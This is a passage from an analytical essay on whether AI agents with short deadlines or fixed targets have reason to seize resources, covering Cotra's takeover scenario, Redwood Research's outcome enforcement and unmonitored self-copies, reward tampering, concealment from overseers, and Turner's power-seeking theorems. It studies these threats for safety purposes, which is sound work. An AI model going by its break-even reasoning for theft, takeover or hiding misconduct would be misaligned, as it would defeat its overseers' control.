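A deadline therefore affects the decision in two opposing ways. It shortens the time in which the agent can use what it takes, which favors honest work. But as the deadline gets closer, an agent whose work is going badly runs out of honest ways to recover. That agent has the strongest reason to seize resources, and stopping it would take an inhibition worth 37 points instead of two.

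These numbers apply to an agent that maximizes its expected score, which Carlsmith's framework doesn't require. The framework also allows for less obvious drawbacks. Carlsmith notes that a person might decide against theft because it sounds stressful and like a lot of work. Similarly, an agent might leave the servers alone because moving its work onto them would be a nuisance.

Carlsmith attributes the traditional confidence that AIs would seize power to the older literature's focus on a superintelligence that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such an AI wouldn't need to worry about failure, and if it was averse to one route, it could choose another. It would therefore go rogue even if it only slightly preferred having the power. If takeover is harder or the routes are fewer, whether an AI would attempt it depends on the details of its options and motives.

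A small theft can be easy in the same sense. If nobody is watching the idle servers, the chance of failure is close to zero, and the agent in the example compares a score of 80 with one of 60. Only an inhibition would then stop it. But an agent in a hurry probably knows only one route and has little time to look for another that its rules don't cover. A rule against using other people's passwords might therefore work better on a hurried agent than on a superintelligence with years to plan.

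Cotra is skeptical about relying on such rules. In the Cold Takes essay, she argues that an AI might well have moral constraints and still take over, since people under the near-absolute control of others who don't share their values wouldn't need to be psychopaths to revolt. She thinks only an extreme form of rule-following would leave humans fully in charge. This objection is stronger when the issue is whether an AI should submit to human control indefinitely, because leaving another team's servers alone until this evening doesn't require such extreme rule-following.

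### Penalties that arrive too late

By definition, an agent gives no weight to a penalty that comes after its horizon of concern. It is less clear whether a particular agent's concern ends as early as its task.

Cold Takes' *Appendices* to Cotra's essay apply this to an AI's own reward. Alex might edit the record of its work before anyone evaluates it, change the scoring website so that a "thumbs down" counts as a "thumbs up", or bribe an employee to alter its score. If people found out later, they would probably go back and give it a large negative reward, or retrain it. Cotra thinks Alex might tamper anyway if it cares about short-term reward for its own sake, but might not if it cares about something longer-term. She considers such tampering more speculative than ordinary manipulation of the evaluators, partly because manipulation may usually be easier with limited time and computing power.

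An agent that doesn't fear later penalties should also be easier to notice. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives two reasons. Most of the AIs it discusses can't wait for people to put them in charge, because the current task or episode is their only opportunity. They also tend not to mind being caught eventually. A developer might see new kinds of cheating on tests, or a blatant attempt to rescue a task that is going badly. A schemer with distant goals would have more reason to behave well until its chances improved.

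Developers could exploit this difference with what Carlsmith calls an honest test. They would offer an AI full control of its reward in an isolated environment, without deceiving it about the situation, and watch what it did. A reward seeker should take the reward, even if this reveals its motives, because it wants nothing beyond the episode. Carlsmith also imagines a model that wants to satisfy its curiosity during the current episode, even by harmful or dishonest means. It would do so in a test even if it knew that it would receive a negative reward and that training would then change its successors' goals. The main difficulty is that an AI may not believe the offer. Redwood Research suggests it might expect developers to interrupt it as soon as it did anything they disliked.

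This openness has a limit, because discovery before the deadline can still ruin the plan. An agent that needs stolen servers until 6 pm has reason to hide the theft until then, but not to clean up the logs afterward. Investigators might easily work out what happened, but too late to prevent it.

Noticing the behavior also helps only if developers respond well. Cotra expects a company in a hurry to give negative rewards for whatever misbehavior it finds. In the Cold Takes essay, she argues that this would teach the AI to avoid actions that people could plausibly punish later, while a takeover swift enough to prevent any punishment would remain attractive. The training would weaken the claim that later penalties don't matter to the AI, but it would also stop the AI from misbehaving openly, which had made it easy to catch.

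### Control as a route to short-term reward

The arguments so far suggest that goals with short deadlines mostly favor small seizures. Cotra gives the most direct reason to think they could favor a very large one. Her Cold Takes essay argues that Alex could give itself the maximum reward if it securely controlled the reward process. It can't count on the maximum while humans remain in control, because people make mistakes and because training works only if better results receive more reward than worse ones. As Alex grows more capable, a takeover becomes more likely to succeed, until attempting one has a higher expected reward than cooperating.

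She argues that this holds under most interpretations of what "reward" means to Alex. If Alex cares about the number in a company database, it could seize the data center and edit the number. If it wants particular people to enter a high score, it could take them hostage. If it wants people to believe that it is doing well, it could control everything they see. None of these interpretations requires Alex to want to fill the universe with anything.

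How good its chances must be depends on how well cooperation already pays. Let c be the share of the maximum reward that Alex expects from cooperating, and f the share it expects after a failed takeover. If success brings the full reward, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success exceeds

(c − f)/(1 − f).

If cooperation brings 95 percent of the maximum and a failed takeover brings nothing, Alex needs a chance of success above 95 percent for a takeover to be worth attempting. If cooperation brings only 60 percent, the chance must be above 60 percent. A milder penalty for failure lowers the threshold. If cooperation brings 95 percent and failure still leaves 80 percent, Alex breaks even at a 75 percent chance of success. The higher reward from control therefore doesn't by itself make a takeover rational, but it does mean that safety would depend on keeping the chance of success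 below the threshold.

A short horizon makes the takeover easier in one respect. If Alex cares about keeping a high number in the database only until midnight, it can give up the data center after that, rather than defend it forever against everyone who might want to correct the number.

But the scenario also relies on a long period before the takeover. Cotra assumes that the company is racing ahead and takes only basic safety measures. Copies of Alex take over its research, improve their own hardware and software, and work so fast that people struggle to understand what is happening. By the time Alex acts, people have given it most of the access it needs. An agent on a three-day task couldn't reach that position in three days, though it could already be in it when the task begins.

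Redwood Research makes a related argument that it calls "outcome enforcement". A sufficiently capable AI might take control from humans to guarantee an outcome they could easily have given it. Even if people currently intend to reward the AI, they are unpredictable and might be in the middle of a chaotic struggle for power, so at some point taking what it wants could become more reliable than depending on them. Redwood Research shares some of the skepticism that wanting reward in one episode would directly motivate an AI to take over the world. It finds the argument more convincing for AIs that care about some longer-term form of success, and it expects outcome enforcement to be a serious threat mainly once AIs are very capable.

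The same post considers a smaller seizure that weaker AIs might attempt, in which an AI starts an unauthorized, unmonitored copy of itself on its developer's computers. Redwood Research worries that this would lead to something worse, because the copy would have a reason to stop people from finding out and could plan how to do so unsupervised. An agent that cares about nothing after tonight would have a reason to prevent discovery only until then. The escalation is therefore much more likely if the AI's horizon is longer than its task, or becomes longer once it is running unsupervised.

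An agent with a short goal might also help with a seizure that someone else has planned. Redwood Research points out that an adversary, human or AI, could promise such an agent the small reward it wants. The reward would have to come within the agent's horizon, so an immediate reward would be more persuasive than a share of the world later. Carlsmith mentions a more exotic version, in which an AI suspects that it is in a simulation whose operators will reward it at once for helping with a takeover. He doesn't regard such cases as central.

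### Deadlines that rivals impose

An AI with distant goals can also be in a hurry. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligence would want to prevent humans from creating rivals, which might even destroy it. The AI doesn't control when a rival will appear, so its deadline depends on other people's work. The site suggests that this could force a young AI to act before it is ready. The threat of shutdown or modification could impose a deadline in the same way.

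Suppose such an AI has a 20 percent chance of taking control today. With a year's preparation its chance would be 60 percent, but there is a 75 percent probability that a rival will have closed off the opportunity by then. Waiting therefore gives it only a 15 percent chance, so it does better to act now. If that probability were 50 percent, waiting would give it a 30 percent chance, and it would do better to wait and prepare.

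If Anyone Builds It also argues that, all else being equal, an AI would prefer faster plans even without a rival, because a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a hundred years. If a plan has a 1 percent chance of being ruined each week, a one-week plan survives 99 percent of the time and a one-year plan about 59 percent. But other things are often not equal. The site also predicts that the AI will hide its activities until humans can no longer interfere, and careful concealment may take time.

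The AI in this argument wants resources for the distant future and is in a hurry only because its opportunity may disappear. It still cares about penalties that come next month, and if it tried to seize resources and failed, it could lose everything it hoped to gain later. The argument therefore doesn't show that a short-term goal favors seizure, though it is sometimes relevant to AIs on short tasks.

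The two kinds of agent should therefore want different things from a seizure. One that needs a result by Friday would take whatever is quickest to use, such as an idle server, and wouldn't mind losing it on Saturday. An agent that fears facing a rival by Friday would want something it could keep, such as a hidden copy of itself outside its developer's control, even if the copy did nothing useful that week.

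## Goals with a fixed target

Even an agent with a fixed target might have a use for enormous resources, because it can never be completely sure that it has met the target.

Bostrom had already imagined an agent counting and recounting 32 paperclips, and he developed the argument in chapter 8 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his example, a programmer tries to restrain a paperclip-making AI by giving it a target, such as one million paperclips, at which it should stop. A reasonable AI would never put the probability of having missed the target at exactly zero, because it could have miscounted or its memory could be wrong. Counting again therefore has a higher expected value than halting, and the AI might keep building machinery to count with. Bostrom calls this outcome "infrastructure profusion".

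### The value of counting again

Suppose an agent has made its paperclips, but there is a 1 percent chance that it miscounted and is short. If there is an error, each recount has a 90 percent chance of finding it, and the agent still has time to make up the shortfall. One recount lowers the chance of an uncorrected error from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and another lowers it to 0.01 percent. Each recount is worth a tenth as much as the one before but still has some value, so if recounting has no drawback, the agent never reaches a point where it should stop.

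However, all the recounts together can raise the chance of success by at most one percentage point, so a tiny drawback is enough to make further recounts not worthwhile. If each recount has a 0.05 percent chance of ruining the whole batch, the agent should stop after two, because the second adds 0.09 percentage points and a third would add only 0.009.

The drawback has to affect the paperclips, though. Threatening to shut the agent down would achieve little, because an agent that has almost certainly finished would lose only the chance to check its work again.

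Bostrom allowed exceptions for an AI with a special kind of motivation and for one whose goal penalizes plans that affect the world too widely. In this example, even a very small penalty could work, but defining "too widely" to cover every plan the AI might think of would be much harder.

The wording of the target also matters. An agent that must make at least a million paperclips can guard against a miscount by making a few thousand extra, which takes far fewer resources than a new computer. This doesn't work if the target is exactly a million. Carlsmith's modest task of making between three and five paperclips allows for error in both directions, since an agent that aims for four still succeeds if it miscounts by one. Extra paperclips wouldn't reassure an agent that doubted its own senses, but such an agent would have to doubt its extra computers too.

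### When the permitted option nearly always works

Bostrom's argument shows that more resources could always be worth something to the agent. Carlsmith's figure of over 99 percent for the modest task suggests they would be worth very little. The figure is tentative and concerns a single task. It also doesn't refute Bostrom's argument about an AI of unlimited ability, but Carlsmith doesn't need it to, because he thinks an AI's goals only have to lead to good results given the options and constraints the AI will actually face. He is mainly interested in early models of roughly human ability, which might do a lot of useful safety research before anyone builds something more powerful.

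The break-even calculation for Cotra's imagined model Alex shows how much protection the 99 percent gives, with one change: even a successful seizure may not guarantee the target. If H is the agent's chance of meeting its target by the best permitted option, S its chance after a successful seizure and F its chance after a failed one, the attempt must succeed with a probability greater than

(H − F)/(S − F).

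If failure ends all hope of meeting the target, F is zero and the break-even probability is H/S. Suppose an agent has a 99.5 percent chance of meeting its target with pliers and wire, and would have a 99.9 percent chance if it controlled a steelworks. Trying to seize the steelworks improves the agent's chances only if the attempt would succeed more than about 99.6 percent of the time. The table shows how quickly this threshold falls as the permitted option gets worse, with the chance of meeting the target after a successful seizure fixed at 99.9 percent.

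| Chance of meeting the target by permitted means | Break-even chance of success if failure ends all hope | Break-even chance of success if failure halves the original chance |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 82.0% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 33.4% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 5.3% |

An agent with a 10 percent chance of meeting its target could triple that chance by trying to seize resources that would guarantee success, even if the attempt works only 30 percent of the time and failure leaves it no chance. If the seized resources gave it only a 50 percent chance of meeting the target, its overall chance would still rise to 15 percent.

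An agent that is already likely to reach its goal may also try to seize resources if there is almost no risk. If only one attempt in a thousand fails, the agent with pliers and wire can raise its chance of success from 99.5 to 99.8 percent. The slightest reluctance to steal would outweigh so small a gain, but an agent with no reluctance would go ahead.

A 99.5 percent chance of success at the start of a job also doesn't stay at 99.5 percent throughout. Suppose the permitted option always works unless the pliers break, which happens in one run out of a hundred, and then it works only half the time. The overall chance is still 99.5 percent. But in a million runs, about ten thousand agents will have broken pliers, and a seizure that works 60 percent of the time would improve their chances.

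An agent that thinks ahead should therefore start with the pliers and steal only if they break. This gives it a 99.6 percent chance of meeting its target, compared with 60 percent if it starts with theft. A developer who tested the agent only on jobs that went smoothly would see no theft, although the agent might have copied a useful password in case it needed one later.

An agent can never reach 99 percent on some fixed targets. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists tasks that leave little room for improvement. Nobody can beat the best human players at tic-tac-toe more often than they already lose, and she guesses that forks are 95 percent as good as they can be. In competitive tasks, by contrast, an opponent can keep taking back whatever the agent gains. An agent told to "finish first in this week's sales ranking" has a fixed target, but the sales it needs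 depend on what its rivals do. If they are also looking for more resources, the agent has nearly as much use for extra resources as an agent with an open-ended goal.

### How a deadline changes the risks worth taking

A gambling example shows how a short deadline affects an agent with a fixed target. The agent starts with 1 unit of money and needs 8. It can bet any amount it has, with a 60 percent chance of winning the amount it bets and a 40 percent chance of losing it. These odds favor the agent, so it should do well with enough time.

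If it has only three rounds, the agent must double its money every time. It has to bet everything on each round and win all three, which happens 0.6³ = 21.6 percent of the time. With no time limit, it can bet a tenth of a unit at a time, and its chance of reaching 8 units before it runs out of money is

(1 − (2/3)¹⁰)/(1 − (2/3)⁸⁰),

or about 98 percent. The exponents are the numbers of tenths it has and needs, and 2/3 is the ratio of its chance of losing a bet to its chance of winning.

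Caution takes a long time, however. By a formula that Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011), in *How to Gamble If You're in a Hurry*, quote for small bets, the agent would play about 343 rounds on average. (Ekhad is Zeilberger's computer, which he credits as a co-author.) They also give a way to find the best bet for any deadline. If f(i, T) is the best possible chance of reaching the target with i units and T rounds left, and p is the chance of winning a round, then

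f(i, T) = max over x of [p·f(i + x, T − 1) + (1 − p)·f(i − x, T − 1)].

The agent considers every bet x, works out its prospects after a win and after a loss, and chooses the bet with the best average. If it can bet any fraction of a unit, this gives the following results:

| Rounds allowed | Best chance of turning 1 unit into 8 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% |
| 10 | 29.6% |
| 20 | 40% |
| 50 | 60% |
| 100 | about 80% |

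Moderate time pressure need not add much risk. Ekhad and Zeilberger consider a gambler who has $100, wants $200, and has a 60 percent chance of winning each even-money bet. Betting everything at once therefore succeeds 60 percent of the time. One-dollar bets make success almost certain but take about 500 rounds. Betting roughly a tenth of the current total each time succeeds 99.99 percent of the time and takes about 45 rounds. A deadline forces an agent to make very risky bets only when it leaves too little time for steady growth.

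### Bold play in unfavorable games

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage gave the classic mathematical treatment of such problems in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). They proved that when the odds are against the gambler and there is no deadline, the best strategy for reaching a target is "bold play", which means betting everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less (Schweinsberg, 2004, *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*). Every extra round gives the house another chance to profit, so the gambler should play as few as possible. With a 40 percent chance of winning each round, a gambler with 1 unit who needs 8 succeeds 6.4 percent of the time by betting boldly and only about 2 percent of the time by betting one unit at a time.

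The theorem doesn't cover the 60 percent game, where the odds favor the gambler. Schweinsberg credits Sheldon Ross with showing that a gambler with favorable odds and no time limit should always make the smallest allowed bet. An agent with favorable odds therefore has no reason to bet everything unless it has a deadline.

Later work extended bold play to unfavorable games with limited time. *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* found bold play optimal when the gambler can bet continuously, and *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems* proved a similar result that also covers discounting. But *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* reports that bold play is not always best for a gambler under time pressure from a debt to a loan shark that grows with each bet.

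An agent with a fixed target can accept odds that an open-ended agent would refuse. In the earlier paperclip model, an agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible would never attempt a seizure if the chance of success multiplied by the gain was less than 1. A fixed-target agent might have a week to make 20 paperclips but be able to make only 7 by permitted means. A one-day theft has a 20 percent chance of giving it four times as many machines, and otherwise it loses everything. Success would yield 24 paperclips, so the theft yields 4.8 on average. An open-ended agent would choose the 7 paperclips it can make by permitted means. The agent that needs 20 would attempt the theft, because it has no other way to reach its target.

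An agent that is about to fail a pass-fail test has nothing to lose, so giving credit for partial success could make it less reckless. If the agent that needs 20 paperclips received credit in proportion to the number it made, up to 20, the 7 paperclips it made honestly would earn 35 percent of full credit, while the theft would earn 20 percent on average.

### An investor with a deadline

Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, considered an investor who can continuously move money between risky and safe assets, and found the policy that maximizes the probability of having a given amount by a given date. A bank would use the same policy to reproduce the payoff of a digital option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if a condition holds when it expires and nothing otherwise.

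In the simplest case, there is one stock and the safe asset pays no interest. If the investor already has a share z of the target and t years remain, the best achievable probability is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) + θ√t),

where θ is the stock's average return divided by its volatility, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With φ for the density of that variable and σ for the stock's volatility, the investor should hold φ(Φ⁻¹(z))/(zσ√t) times their wealth in the stock.

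An investor has half the target and can buy a stock with an average return of 5 percent a year and a volatility of 20 percent. With 25 years left, the investor should begin with 80 percent of their wealth in the stock, and has an 89 percent chance of reaching the target. With one year left, the investor should borrow enough to hold four times their wealth in the stock, for a 60 percent chance. With three months left, the investor should hold eight times their wealth, for a 55 percent chance.

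An investor with 95 percent of the target and a year left should put only about 54 percent of their wealth in the stock, and one who has reached the target should hold none. How much risk an agent should take depends as much on how far it is from its target as on how soon the goal is due. The same agent may therefore do best by being very careful one day and reckless two days later, even though its goal hasn't changed.

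Browne's investor doesn't care how far short of the target they fall. *Hedging goals* (Krabichler and Wunsch, 2023) extended his approach to investors with different degrees of risk aversion, using measures that can account for the size of a shortfall. An AI agent might also care how badly it fails, if only because its developer will look at the result.

### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon observed that people often "satisfice", or accept an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. In *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, several commenters suggested that AI systems could do the same. One proposed letting an AI act on 89 to 95 percent certainty and limiting the energy, computation and space it could use, but added that Bostrom thought such limits extremely difficult to get right.

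Satisficing answers the argument about endless counting. An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success would have no reason to continue after its first count, which left only a 1 percent chance of error.

Satisficing allows restraint but doesn't require it. Suppose a plan using pliers and wire has a 99.5 percent chance of success, a plan using stolen machines has a 96 percent chance, and both are good enough. An agent that maximizes its chance of success would reject the theft, but a satisficer has no preference between the two. Its choice depends on how it searches. If it considers permitted methods first and stops when it finds one that works, it will never consider theft on an easy task. If it picks at random from acceptable plans, and one in a thousand involves theft, then a million tasks will produce about a thousand thefts. A satisficer could also delegate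 the job to another AI that maximizes, since that may be good enough too.

The difference reverses when the agent is unlikely to succeed. If honest work has a 10 percent chance of success and theft has a 30 percent chance, the maximizer steals, while a satisficer that requires a 95 percent chance rejects both. The satisficer might then report that it can't do the job, which would be safe. It might also lower its standard, which may make the theft acceptable, or keep searching for a plan that meets the standard, which could be more drastic than the theft. A developer who relies on satisficing therefore has to decide what the agent does when no plan is good enough.

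Grace gives a more general reason to expect restraint. No physical system can work out the best action in every situation, so real agents only approximate maximizers. She describes a range of systems for keeping a room at 68 degrees, from a thermostat to one that would upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire. Many useful systems might be far less extreme than the latter. They would make an outcome more likely without looking for strange new ways to bring it about, as an employee can try to make a supermarket chain profitable without considering mind control.

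Grace thinks commercial pressure could favor such systems, because employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. That seems right for routine work, but customers with difficult problems may want an agent that keeps trying other methods after the obvious ones fail, and those are the jobs where it is most likely to fail. Grace also notes that humans are already enough like maximizers to be alarming, even though they may not be very far along the range.

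### Giving an AI the cheap thing it wants

Redwood Research proposes satisfying an AI's preferences when they are easy to satisfy, partly to avoid needless conflict, since withholding something easy to give turns a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. For example, a developer could give an AI the high score it wants on its current job, as long as nobody catches it behaving dangerously. The proposal applies only if satisfying the preferences doesn't make the AI much less useful or substantially increase the risk that it develops more ambitious goals.

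A developer that guarantees an AI a higher score for honest work raises H in the formula for break-even probability. If the AI expects 70 percent of the maximum score from honest work, and a failed seizure would leave it with nothing, it should attempt any seizure with more than a 70 percent chance of securing the maximum. If the developer guarantees it 99 percent, a seizure needs more than a 99 percent chance of success to be worth attempting.

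The guarantee works only if the AI loses it by misbehaving. If the AI would still get 98 percent after a failed attempt, the break-even probability falls to 50 percent. The AI must also believe the offer. If it thinks the developer has only an even chance of keeping the promise, and that it will otherwise get its usual 70 percent, it expects 84.5 percent from cooperating, which protects the developer much less. Redwood Research expects that AIs able to learn during deployment would discover that developers had lied to them and stop trusting later offers. Breaking one promise for a small gain could therefore make a developer's future promises ineffective.

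One speculative proposal is to give an AI full marks whatever the quality of its work. An AI that wanted only a high score would then have no reason to do the work well. Redwood Research's central case is instead an AI that mostly wants to help and can't yet overpower its developers, but whose drive to score well makes its safety research careless. Satisfying that drive might let it concentrate on parts of the research that are hard to check, which would be valuable.

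Satisfying some AIs would also require large concessions from their developers. Redwood Research describes an AI that wants to be the system doing the work throughout its deployment, and perhaps to do the most important work. To satisfy it, the developer would have to give up the freedom to replace it.

An AI with a modest goal may still not cooperate, because rivals can also offer to satisfy that goal, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it more reliable to use force than to trust a promise. Redwood Research therefore thinks that offering to satisfy such goals might extend the period in which these AIs cooperate, but would not work indefinitely as they become more capable. It would prefer that developers avoid creating unintended motivations, and ideally slow down development to make sure they do.

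## What the mathematical results on power-seeking say about short horizons

The examples so far gave each agent a known goal, such as making paperclips or earning a high score. But instrumental convergence is a claim about agents whose goals nobody knows, and several researchers have tried to prove what such agents tend to do. Their theorems treat time differently, and some apply only to an agent willing to wait.

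### A formal definition of power

A Markov decision process models an agent that makes a series of decisions. At each step, the agent is in some state and chooses an action. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state, and every state has a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor of γ per step.

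Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They treated each way of assigning rewards to states as a possible goal. The power of a state s is then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in s itself and V(s, γ) is the highest discounted total the agent can earn starting from s. The average runs over the possible reward assignments, weighted by how likely each one is. The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front turns the total into a weighted average per step, since the total itself would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

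In the main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Each room has two positions. In the right-hand room the agent can stay in either position indefinitely. In the left-hand room it can stay in only one and must leave the other after a single step. Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so that a single reward averages 1/2 and the better of two averages 2/3. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2 and each position in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, whatever the discount factor γ. The left-hand position where the agent can stay has a power of 2/3 when γ is close to 0, but this falls to about 0.58 as γ approaches 1. An agent that looks only one step ahead has two choices from that position, just as it does in the right-hand room, so the restriction on the left matters only to an agent that cares about later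 steps.

### More options on the same schedule

Turner and colleagues proved that going right tends to be at least as good as going left at every discount factor if two conditions hold. First, the paths available on the right must contain a copy of those on the left, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states can turn every left path into a right path. Second, the agent must have no other way into either room.

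"Tends to" here means that, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many ways of reshuffling those rewards make it optimal to go right as make it optimal to go left. The proof pairs up the reshufflings. If one makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives another that makes right strictly better, so left can never have a majority. Because the right-hand room also has a path with no counterpart on the left, right comes out strictly ahead for some goals at any γ between 0 and 1.

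The proof works for an agent with a short horizon because a copied path visits the matching states at the same times, so discounting reduces the rewards on both paths equally. If stealing computing power let an agent do everything it could do before, on the same schedule, and also gave it new options, the result would apply however short the agent's horizon. But Turner and colleagues describe the required symmetries as hard to satisfy, and the need for matching times is one reason.

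### When the extra options take time

Suppose an agent can move into state A now, or spend one unrewarded step to reach a choice among three other states. The four rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent stays where it ends up. With N steps left, A pays its reward N times, while the detour pays the best of three rewards N − 1 times. If a is the reward in A and M is the best of the three, the detour is better when

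a < M·(N − 1)/N.

Since a is uniform, the chance that it falls below any given number between 0 and 1 is that number. M averages 3/4, so the detour is optimal with probability 0.75·(N − 1)/N. The table compares this with a fairer choice, in which reaching A also takes one unrewarded step.

| Steps left | Chance that the detour is optimal | Chance that the three-way choice is optimal if reaching A takes equally long |
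|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 67.5% | 75% |
| 100 | 74.25% | 75% |

When an agent chooses between a route to one option and an equally long route to three, the route to three is better for 75 percent of goals, even with two steps left. If only the route to three involves a delay, the single option is better for most goals with two steps left, but the three options are better for most goals with ten. With two steps left, a route with a one-step delay can't be optimal for more than half of all goals, even if it leads to a million states.

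With discounting and no deadline, the probability is 0.75γ, so the detour is optimal for most goals only if γ is above 2/3. The two formulas agree when γ = 1 − 1/N, so a discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a ten-step deadline in this example.

The delay breaks the copy condition, because relabeling can turn A into one of the three states behind the detour but can't change when the agent arrives. At γ = 0.9, an agent that goes straight to A spends a discounted total of 9 steps in it. An agent that takes the detour spends 8.1 in its final state and 0.9 on the way, and no relabeling can make the two sets of totals match.

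The copy condition is sufficient but not necessary for the result, and a delay doesn't always make the detour suboptimal for most goals. If the step on the way carried a random reward like any other state, the detour would be optimal with probability 0.5 + 0.25γ, which is never below half. The reversal happens because the step carries no reward, just as the agent in the paperclip model made no paperclips on the day it spent stealing machines. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a similar formula for an agent with one path going up and two alternatives. The probability that going up is optimal is (3 − γ)/6, which falls from one half at γ = 0 to one third at γ = 1. The same formula describes a detour to two final states with a random reward on the way.

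### The patient limit

Turner and colleagues get much broader results at γ = 1, where the agent maximizes its average reward per step over unlimited time. Rewards along the way make no difference, and only the states the agent can occupy or cycle through forever matter. For most goals, it is optimal to head for the larger collection of such states. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who moves left into a ghost ends up stuck on the "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of lasting situations. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most goals, although few of them resemble the game's own scoring. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthened the result for the example with two rooms, from at least half of the reshufflings of any reward assignment to at least three quarters.

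In these theorems, delay doesn't count against an option, because any finite wait is negligible over unlimited time. An agent with γ close to 0 would compare only the two states it could enter next, so with random rewards it would walk into the ghost about half of the time.

In the same paper, Turner and colleagues conjecture that when the discount factor γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They proved that power changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1. They left the corresponding result about which actions are optimal to later work.

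The longer the resources take to acquire, the closer γ must be to 1 for the detour to be optimal for most goals. If the detour takes k unrewarded steps, it is optimal with probability 0.75γᵏ. It is therefore optimal for most goals if it takes at most 40 steps at γ = 0.99, or at most three at γ = 0.9. Whether a discount factor is high enough depends on the particular acquisition, just as whether a deadline is long enough depends on the payback time.

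Even a fully patient agent won't always go where it would have the most power. Turner and colleagues give an example at γ = 1 in which one action leads to a position with power 3/4 and another to a position with power 2/3, but the more powerful position is the better choice for only a third of goals. It gives access to three final states instead of two, and the extra state is the best one for a third of goals. For the rest, the agent does better to take the more direct route. A position with high power is good on average across goals, but most goals may still favor a different one.

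### Power for an agent that looks one step ahead

Turner proved that as γ approaches 0, power approaches the average, across goals, of the best reward the agent can get on its next step, so it doesn't disappear. If rewards are independent and follow the same distribution in every state, a state with more next-step choices has more power when γ is low enough. A state has the maximum possible power if the agent can be sure of reaching any state from it in one step.

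Impatience can therefore reverse which of two positions is more powerful. Suppose one position offers three next states that all lead to the same dead end, while another leads through one forced step to a permanent choice among ten states. With uniform rewards, the first has more power only if γ is below about 0.38. For an agent that cares mainly about the next few minutes, a working password for one server could give more power than a majority stake in a company that will build a data center next year.

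Turner also worked out what a forced delay does. If an agent must pass through ℓ states before it has any choice, its power is

(1 − γ^ℓ) × (the average reward) + γ^ℓ × (its power on arrival).

A position with a choice among three permanent states at the end of ten forced steps has a power of about 0.73 at γ = 0.99 and 0.59 at γ = 0.9. A position with no choices has a power of 0.5, so at γ = 0.9 the delay removes about two thirds of the power that the choice would add if it were immediate.

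Some of the results suggest that an impatient agent has more reason than a patient one to care about what it holds now. If an agent can move back and forth between two states in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, Turner and colleagues show that the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. Turner extends this to environments in which every state can eventually lead to every other. In those environments, all states have equal power at γ = 1, because the agent can always reach the state it wants. For example, a patient agent that could rent a server at any time gains almost nothing by holding one today, while an agent that needs an answer in the next few minutes might gain a lot.

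All these definitions assume that the agent acts optimally. Turner and colleagues point out that an agent may be able to reach a valuable state without knowing how, and they define a version of power that counts only the best plans the agent knows. In their example, a state offers three outcomes, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. An agent that learns by trying actions at random would in practice do better in a state with two outcomes it could find easily. A deadline makes this problem worse by limiting the time to search.

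### Resources that must arrive in time

Markov decision processes don't represent resources separately. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) includes them explicitly in the model mentioned earlier, in which an agent allocates resources across regions. Each allocation determines which actions the agent can take in a region. Only the final state of the universe has value, and there is no discounting, so the agent doesn't care how long it takes to reach that state.

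"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" defines a "cheap lunch" as a plan for one region that yields resources and eventually replaces any it uses up, such as building solar panels that later generate more energy than was used to make them. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there would supply resources for a better plan elsewhere than the agent could carry out without them. Then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there.

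The theorem requires the resources to be available at each step where the better plan uses them. Solar panels that take two years to generate the energy used to make them would not meet this condition for a plan that ends on Friday.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy universe made of bits. The agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1 in the regions it cares about. Changing a bit takes one unit of energy, and the agent gets a unit by permanently burning a bit. If there are enough zeros elsewhere, it burns all or all but one of the bits in a region it doesn't care about. This is because if two unburned bits remained, the agent could always add a few more steps to its plan and do better, so the proof relies on the agent having extra time.

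A deadline would change how much the agent burns. The agent can burn only one bit per region at each step, and it can use the energy from the next step on. With ten steps, it has no use for more than nine bits from a region of a thousand. It still has a reason to burn those nine, and nothing in the model gives it a reason not to. The deadline protects most of the region only because the agent burns bits slowly. An agent that could burn a hundred bits per step would burn about a hundred times as many if it had a use for the energy.

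Computing power might let an agent act more often before its deadline. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention a variant of their model, which they call somewhat ad hoc, in which the agent's actions normally take effect only once every hundred turns, but more often if it acquires certain resources. An agent with 500 turns left could then act five times, or fifty times if a resource let it act every ten turns. The resource would be worth having early and nearly worthless in the last few turns.

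### How much the theorems predict

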